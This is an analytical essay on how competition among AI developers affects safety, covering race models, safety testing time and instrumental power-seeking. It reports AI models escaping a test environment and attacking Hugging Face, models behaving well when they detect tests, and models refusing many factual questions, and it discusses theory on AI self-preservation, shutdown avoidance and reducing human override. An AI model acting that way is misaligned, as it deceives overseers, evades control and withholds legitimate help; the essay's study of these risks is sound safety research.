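A large lead may not be safe either if the rivals are hostile enough. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when countries deploy a risky technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile, a larger lead makes the race more dangerous, presumably because the follower would rather gamble than accept defeat. A leader may therefore not be able to use a long lead to test its system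 in peace.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the chance of disaster. The more those precautions matter, the riskier the race becomes, because safety becomes a public good. Each country bears the full burden of its own precautions, but both countries benefit from them.

### More firms sharing the same resources

That model has only two countries, so it can't show what happens when more competitors join. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources, such as chips and researchers, between speed and safety. As the number of firms in the model grows, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

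A firm with no rivals would gain from speed only by getting the benefits earlier, while a firm with rivals also gains by beating them to the prize. Beating rivals brings no net gain to the industry as a whole, because one firm's win is another's loss, but firms still divert resources from safety to do it.

In this model, giving firms more resources always speeds up AGI, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous. When there are few firms, they may spend enough of the extra resources on safety to reduce the risk. Above a critical number of firms, more resources increase the risk. Dziuda therefore suggests, in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), limiting the number of competitors and giving those that remain enough support to work on both speed and safety.

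The risk also depends on how much the competitors prioritize safety. A government project that put safety first would add a competitor, but it could still reduce the risk by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

### More labs with their own computing power

A new lab might instead bring its own chips. The economist Gan (2026) models this case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making AI more capable and serving customers. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hoped to gain.

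Slowing down helps because safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab understands more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. Gan defines a lab's hurdle as the smallest reduction in danger that would make the lab accept one more month of delay. He measures it in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small.

If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab's chance of winning changes. A month's delay only makes the money arrive later, a loss Gan puts at r = 0.25% a month. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least that much.

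A racing lab that slows down alone also loses some of its chance at the prize. This costs it another κ(N − 1)π/N, where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a month's head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The lab also gets less safety in return, because its delay reduces only its own 1/N share of the danger. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile only if a slowdown by the whole industry would reduce the hazard by N times the lab's cost:

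hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

For three labs, Gan sets κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. With the same prize, the hurdle without a common rule is 5.0% for two labs and 10.6% for four.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
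| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Four and five labs get the same result because both groups reach the limit of 95%, with the other 5% reserved for safety.

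The 75% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability, and chose the value of κ that produces this split. From these assumptions, the model estimates how the risk changes when the number of labs or the rules change.

If the starting figure is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller drop in percentage points, and the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month. If the starting figure is below about 12%, no value of κ fits Gan's assumption about racing speed. He notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

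The 6% also depends on an optimistic assumption about safety research. In Gan's calibration, each year of research makes any later system almost two-thirds less dangerous, so after 69 months a system is only about 0.3% as dangerous as it would have been without research. If research didn't make systems safer, even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down, because waiting would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. A rule that allowed just one extra year would still leave a 47% risk.

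The effect of adding labs depends on how their dangers combine. Gan's figures in the table assume that the industry's total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If every new lab adds its own danger instead, each lab may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises with each added lab from one to five in the cases Gan calculated.

### Slowing down alone, and publishing everything

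One careful lab can't do much to reduce the risk in Gan's model. If one of three labs slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on capability from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, but this reduction is only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic that rivals will follow a firm that convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, whether rivals follow depends on the number of labs, N. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab would keep without winning. Any prize is large enough with two labs, but with five it has to be more than 15 times what each would keep, and if it is smaller the rivals speed up. A lab that slows down voluntarily is therefore more likely to make its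 rivals speed up when there are many of them.

Complete publication would work much better. If every lab immediately published each discovery about capability, none could get ahead, so moving faster would no longer help any lab win. Each lab's research would also advance the whole industry, so each would take account of the full danger it added. With both reasons for racing gone, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. Plan A relies on part of this effect when it requires frontier developers to do their research in public.

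Gan describes releasing research findings as they happen, which goes much further than publishing the weights of a finished model. Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and labs might hold back their best ideas. Gan also leaves out that foreign competitors could read the results. Monitoring how much labs spend on safety wouldn't have the same effect as publication, because it wouldn't give their discoveries to competitors. Nor would the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety audits that sets no limit on speed.

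### Racing at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that firms may keep racing even when the danger is so great that achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Staying out doesn't protect a firm from a catastrophe that a rival causes, so it may as well try to win.

The finance researcher Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows this with two countries. The leader pays a cost I to deploy its AI. With probability π the AI is aligned and the leader wins a prize V. Otherwise both countries suffer a loss of D. (Here π is the chance of alignment, not the prize share in Gan's formula.) If the follower gets no part of the prize, the payoffs are:

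leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster means a loss of 1,000, deployment costs 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned. Leading is then worth −130 and following −200. If the disaster is twice as bad, the values fall to −330 and −400, so leading is still better by 70. With the original numbers, a country will try to lead for any prize above 12.5, although it can expect to benefit only if the prize is above 262.5. The range between these two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", widens as the disaster gets worse.

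Racing becomes even more attractive if each country trusts itself more than its rival. If a country thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned but its rival's has only a 70% chance, the advantage of leading in this example rises from 70 to 170. Doubling the assumed harm from a disaster raises it to 270. The people most afraid of catastrophe can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Both countries may believe their own AI is safer, though at most one of them can be right.

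Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the example, that share would have to reach about 49% to eliminate the suicide region. A developer that expected to rule the world would also have little reason to keep a promise to share the prize.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Tan compares only leading with following, which leaves out the possibility that both countries wait to deploy. People who think this is unrealistic often call the race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced.

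*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma if the danger is large enough. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a country, losing is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to everyone. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the expected payoff for the country named in each row.

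| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| Country races | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Each country does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, whether that is pausing or racing, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

The race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. At 5%, for example, racing against a rival that has paused is worth 0.5, while pausing is worth 0. In general, if winning is worth W and the catastrophe has size D, an agreement is stable without punishments only if the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D).

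Hunter Ash, whom the post quotes, had argued that deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%", because a country could build AI in secret and win before anyone could respond. The threshold is 50% only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. A commenter objected that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe. Few governments are likely to think that way, but some AI developers might.

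Ash's point about secrecy is harder to answer. With the numbers in the table, pausing makes sense for a country only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause too. Trusting everyone to pause is harder with more competitors. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all four will is only 41%. Inspection could raise that chance, and it would be easier with fewer developers.

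The stag hunt and Tan's model are compatible, since Tan describes what happens once each side expects the other to race. A country can create that expectation by racing, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns. Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar result in a two-player model for RAND. According to Tan, their game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to one where cooperation is stable once the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

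### People and language models in the same race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired about 340 people to play companies in a race. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won a large prize, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

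The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, although they had expected safer play at 90%. People's general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind took more risks than those who were ahead. These last findings are less certain because they came from analyses the researchers hadn't planned.

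The experiment's results don't fit well with models in which competitors calculate their best move. In one version of the researchers' model, where successful strategies spread through a population, 98% of choices are unsafe when the maximum risk is 60%, but only 2% are when it is 90%. The people in the experiment reacted much less sharply to the difference in risk. The model fitted their choices better when the researchers added a lot of random behaviour.

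In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is closer to the theory's predictions than people's choices were.

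Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. This is only weak evidence against the mathematical models, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

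The language models' choices may be weak evidence of how real developers would behave. Telling a model that its company's chief executive liked taking risks raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, though larger models may do better.

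In both experiments, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, including careful developers. The experiments therefore show how competitors respond to falling behind, but they don't test Tan's claim that people will ignore a disaster they would all share.

### What the models take for granted

Most of these models leave out what happens after the race and give nearly all the reward to one winner. Competitors have less reason to cut corners on safety if the runner-up can still do well. Gan finds that halving the effect of a head start reduces the risk from 75% to 49%. The current race looks more like this milder one, because several AI companies earn large revenues and followers catch up within months. But a company that expects self-improvement to put one system far ahead will behave as if the winner takes everything, even if that expectation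 is wrong.

The models also assume that making AI safer slows a team down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. Rendall and colleagues rely on a similar assumption in their case against racing. The assumption holds for a month spent testing a finished system, but less well for research that makes a model better at following instructions, because customers will pay for that. If most safety work were like that research, competition might encourage it.

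Making safety research more productive may reduce the risk less than expected, because labs may respond by racing faster. In Gan's model, a 25% increase in productivity would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

Finally, the competitors in these models know how dangerous their choices are, while real developers don't. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may see a prisoner's dilemma where one that puts it at 20% sees a stag hunt, and the two could fail to reach an agreement even if both were honest. The RAND model suggests that incentives will favour faster development until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. The experiment with human players suggests that such an understanding may not be enough, because those players knew the exact odds and still took more risks when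 they fell behind.

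## How much time rivals leave for safety testing

In the race models, safety is a single quantity that a developer can trade for speed. In practice, much of what the developer trades is testing time. Once it has finished a model, it can immediately sell it or use it to help build the next one, or it can first spend weeks finding out how the model behaves. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count the pressure to deploy before adequate testing among the factors that make every other AI risk worse. It is harder to say how much rivalry shortens testing, because developers rarely publish how long they test.

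### What takes time

Testers give a model tasks related to biological weapons and cyberattacks to find out what it could help malicious users do. They put it in situations where it could deceive its users or cheat, to see how it behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. They also look for prompts that get round its refusals, to check whether its safeguards work.

Computers can do much of this testing quickly, because a developer can run thousands of automated tests at once and add machines to finish sooner. Tests that rely on people take longer. An expert needs time to learn how a new model behaves. To test whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers have to recruit the novices, let them do the work and compare them with people who had no such help. Some abilities become apparent only after long use. One person who tested OpenAI's GPT-4 told the Financial Times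 that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months.

Repairs take time as well. If testers find a serious fault, the developer may have to retrain the model and then repeat the tests, since fixing one fault can introduce another. If testing takes six weeks, retraining four and retesting two, the whole process takes twelve weeks. A developer that has set aside only six weeks can find the fault but can't fix it on schedule, and will be tempted to decide that it isn't serious.

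Testing before release can also come too late, because developers often first use a new model inside the company to write code and run experiments. A misaligned model would then have had access to the company's computers before the tests began.

### What a three-month lead buys

Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before its nearest rival can match it. If the rival doesn't slow down, the leader can test for at most three months before losing its lead. If it tests for two months, it will be only one month ahead. If its methods leak and the rival can copy them in six weeks, the most it can test before losing its lead falls to six weeks. When there are several rivals, the limit depends on how soon the first of them can catch up.

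Uncertainty about how far behind a rival is leaves even less time for safety testing. A leader that thinks its rival is between one and five months behind, and is determined not to lose its place, will plan as if the gap is one month.

A developer can train its next model while it tests the current one for release. If it tests every model for three months, each product reaches customers three months later, but the delays don't add up from one model to the next. Keeping a new model from the company's own researchers slows research more, because they use each model to help build the next.

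Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a rule of this second kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published that November. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Ninety days is about the whole of a three-month lead. But researchers would go on working with the previous model, so they would lose much less than 90 days of progress. If the new model makes research f times as fast as the old one did, a wait of W days costs

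W × (1 − 1/f)

days of research at the new pace. With f at 1.25, a 60-day wait costs 12 days and a 90-day wait costs 18. With f at 2, they cost 30 and 45. The loss recurs with every generation, so six separate 60-day waits would cost 72 days in the first case and 180 in the second.

More detailed models also give modest delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much later AI would fully automate AI research and then nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much later superintelligence would arrive. Both used modelling from the AI Futures Project, so the estimates aren't independent.

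| Length of wait | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

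Amodei had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first essay on the subject, that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time. They are probably right about a 60-day wait, since 126 days is only about a third of a year. But besides delaying superintelligence, a wait would guarantee testers two or three months with each major model before it began to shape the next one. A waiting period alone doesn't ensure that developers would use those months for testing.

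A law that made every American developer wait would not change which of them was ahead. But it wouldn't bind Chinese companies, so a delay of three to five months could use up much of the short American lead unless China slowed down too. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead, and therefore an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that deal. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He does favour coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomed a new hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents.

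### Signs that testing has become shorter

The best-known evidence is a Financial Times report from April 2025, based on eight people familiar with the matter. Summarizing that report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models, with fewer resources than before. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and links the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be a third to a half of the testing time for GPT-4, and many times what these testers described.

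OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true, and rivalry may also have played a part. OpenAI had few close competitors while it was testing GPT-4 and several by 2025, and the race models would lead us to expect less testing as competition increases. But by 2025 OpenAI was also releasing models more often, many of them smaller advances on the previous one, and it could reuse tests it had already built. Comparing two periods at one company can't separate these explanations.

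Months before OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives about security. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The employees had complained that poor monitoring left the company unable to judge how advanced the models were or to keep them safe. They said OpenAI took no extra precautions in response, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026).

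In this case, the executives said they hurried because of the release date. But we don't know whether a rival's plans determined that date, and a company without competitors can also have impatient customers and investors. More days of testing might not have helped, because the models did the damage during a test. The company needed better monitoring and a more secure test environment, which would have taken time to build before the tests began.

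### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies explicitly account for competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to lower those requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

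The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves little once the same danger is available elsewhere. The conditions are real limits, but they tie OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful developer at the frontier. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one will drop an important safeguard, as with the unilateralist's curse.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It argued that stopping alone would do little good while competitors pressed ahead. It said instead that it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This policy follows the argument for a single leader and has the same weakness. Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few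 months apart," so Anthropic may seldom have a clear enough lead for the policy to require a long delay.

### Pressure to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They appealed to the government because no single company could make the others slow down.

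Amodei followed in September, for two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet. He said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers by studying them. If he is right, researchers can learn much more from a month of testing now than they could have in 2023.

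The same alarm led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should check them again, and a board committee should oversee the results and make sure problems get fixed.

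The Accord is voluntary and doesn't cover speed, so an auditor who discovered that testers had only five days couldn't require the company to give them more. Gan points out that companies also don't have to publish the audit results. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start." The Accord's text leaves room for later laws. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but an agreement among competitors to slow their research might break competition law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this kind of reason.

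Outside assessors may do more for testing than the Accord's general language. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

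Assessors who already work inside a company can examine how it trains a model before the model is finished. They can prepare their tests early and spend less of the time before release learning how everything works. They can also see whether managers cut a test short. Amodei wants the law to require such access, risk assessments before training and internal use, and outside testing. He also wants it to let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk.

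*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, acting alone, put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, but Lifland's modelling suggests that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

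These judgements are compatible, because a company that releases a product six weeks late can lose half of a three-month market lead while its researchers keep making discoveries that they can use when training starts. The delay is therefore decent evidence that a company will accept a commercial cost for safety when rivals are close, but weaker evidence that voluntary delays can slow the field. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

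By the end of September, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and said that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale within two months. Axios reported in November that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models.

A company that withholds a model from the public prevents customers from misusing it, but may widen its lead over rivals if its own researchers keep using the model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

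### Whether a lone developer would test more

A developer without rivals would have the time for safety testing that supporters of a single leader want, but might not use that time. Managers can convince themselves that a model is safe when they want to release it, and a company that has never faced a competitor's criticism may not know how weak its tests are.

Rivals can supply some of that criticism. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

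These models were already on the market, though. Testing an unreleased model would show a competitor what was coming, and the companies would have to trust each other not to use what they learned. It would also take up part of the time before release. Cross-testing is therefore easiest after release, when it is too late to keep a bad model off the market, though it can still improve the tests for the next model.

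Competition might also reward safety directly. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract good employees and other companies then copy them. He says that when recruits tell a company they turned it down because of one of Anthropic's practices, the company usually becomes more interested in that practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and he thinks the standard it sets for responsible practice is still far too low.

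Mowshowitz's objection is strongest when applied to testing time. Recruits and customers can see whether a company publishes risk reports or lets in outside assessors, but they usually can't see how long its testers had. Competition for a good reputation is therefore more likely to improve the visible parts of safety work than to lengthen the tests, unless someone publishes how long the tests took.

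A lone developer could hire outside assessors to find its faults instead of relying on competitors, but it could also dismiss them, and outsiders might have no comparable model to check its claims against. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI and can learn from one company what to look for in the other. Several developers under a common waiting period would keep this advantage without fearing that a rival would overtake them during the tests.

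### When a model suspects a test

More time for testing helps less if a model behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 200 situations it treats as real, and never in those it treats as tests. If it treated every test as real, about 600 tests would give a 95% chance of catching the dangerous behavior. If it recognized nine out of ten tests, testers would need about 6,000 for the same chance, and if it recognized all of them, no number of tests would be enough.

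A developer can run ten times as many automated tests fairly cheaply, but it can't easily find ten times as many experts. Many of the extra tests would also be similar, so a model that recognised one as a test might recognise them all.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

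Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, studying what happens inside the model, or monitoring it closely in real work. These methods need research as well as testing, and nobody knows how long the research will take. A fixed wait of 60 or 90 days may be long enough to apply a good test but not to invent one. This is one reason to doubt rules that let development continue as soon as a model passes. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects decisions to block particular models to involve disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is immature. A limit on computing power would slow development even if the tests missed a problem.

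### Data that would help

The press accounts describe one company on a few occasions, so they can't show how strongly rivalry affects testing in general. A better record would give, for each major model, the dates when training ended, employees began using the model for research, testing started and finished, and the company released it. It would also include the hours experts spent on testing, because automation can let a company finish in fewer days without testing less.

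Researchers could then check whether the same company tests similar models for less time when a rival is close behind. They would have to account for automation, which grew over the same years as competition. Surprise releases would be especially useful. If a company cut its planned tests from eight weeks to three just after a competitor announced a new model, the competitor would be the likely reason. Assessors would need to see the original schedule as well as the final one, since a company that expected competition might have planned short tests from the start.

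They would also need the date each serious fault was found, including faults found after release. If testers find nearly all of them in the first two weeks, a developer that stops testing after a month misses few faults. If testers are still finding dangerous capabilities in the eighth week, as the GPT-4 tester described, even a 60-day wait leaves almost no time for repairs.

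## How rivals affect an AI's reasons to seek power

Rivals could affect how AI systems behave, as well as how their developers do. A powerful AI might see another as a threat and try to gain power first. But the other system would also be an obstacle, so a takeover attempt would be more likely to fail. How much either effect matters depends on whether advanced AI systems would seek power at all.

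### Why very different goals might lead to power

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2007) argued that a system with a harmless goal could still behave harmfully. He expected sufficiently advanced AIs of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals from interference, and gather resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning they will be present unless designers counteract them.

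*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) illustrates the argument with a chess-playing robot. More computing power would improve its game, and money would pay for chess books and tutors. An AI could also make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less. But each copy would usually still try to survive, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

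Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more generally that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as doing so didn't require giving up anything it cared about.

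Bostrom was more confident about what an AI would do without rivals than with them. He thought a superintelligent singleton with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources without limit, eventually from other star systems. An AI competing with its equals might find that others already held those resources, or that expanding wasn't worthwhile. He wrote that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates an AI's reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". But he thought an AI that could become the first superintelligence, and so gain a decisive advantage, would have a clear reason to hurry and would place a very high value on making itself more intelligent.

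### What the theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this argument mathematically. It considers an agent in a world with a finite number of states, each of which gives a certain reward. The agent always follows the best plan for collecting rewards. In one example, it makes an irreversible choice between shutting down, entering a room on the left and entering a room on the right. Shutdown is a single, permanent state. The left room has one place where the agent can stay put, and the right room has two.

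Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and could remain forever in any of four states, one of which is shutdown. If we assign any set of rewards to the states in every possible way, shutdown has the highest reward of the four in only about a quarter of the assignments. In the rest, the agent does better by staying on.

Turner and colleagues proved that, whatever rewards we start with, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of their arrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this to at least three-quarters for the two-room example. The proportion grows with the number of things an agent could do by staying on. In Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best for the player under perhaps only one set of rewards in a million.

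The theorems also cover power, which Turner and colleagues define as an agent's ability to do well at many different goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single state, while an agent that can choose the better of two states has a power of 2/3. For most ways of assigning rewards, an agent has at least as much power in a state with more options.

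These results assume an agent that always knows exactly which state it is in and plans perfectly, whereas real AI systems have incomplete information and make planning mistakes. The theorems also give equal weight to every arrangement of rewards, although developers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledged both limits but expected their main conclusions to hold without perfect information and planning.

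The theorems don't show what one agent would do to another. Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. But they said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

### From an incentive to a prediction

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow distinguishes having power from pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he cares more about the time it would take. Likewise, an AI might benefit from controlling the world and still have no good reason to attempt it.

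Gallow asks what we should expect from a superintelligent agent if its desires are random. In a single choice between two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would save its life or make it rich. When there are more actions or later choices to consider, he finds that the agent tends to favour actions that have more predictable results, preserve its desires, or leave it more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one illustration with three possible actions, the agent has a 38% chance of choosing the most predictable one, compared with 33% without any bias.

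A bias towards predictable results could give an AI a reason to attack a rival or a reason not to. Removing the rival might make the future easier to predict, but starting a war could make it much harder. Gallow similarly argues that if an AI is very disruptive, its survival may leave more to chance than its destruction.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies with an argument that doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. It treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal, so the AI always has some reason to reduce that ability. However, the argument gives the direction of this motive but not its strength, so, as the paper acknowledges, it provides only "an incentive, not a prediction".

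Thorstad (2026) claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the argument for catastrophe needs much more than an incentive to seek power. Money would help most people achieve their goals, and most people pursue some, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it. Similarly, an AI might want some power without wanting so much that it would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments show that AIs would go that far.

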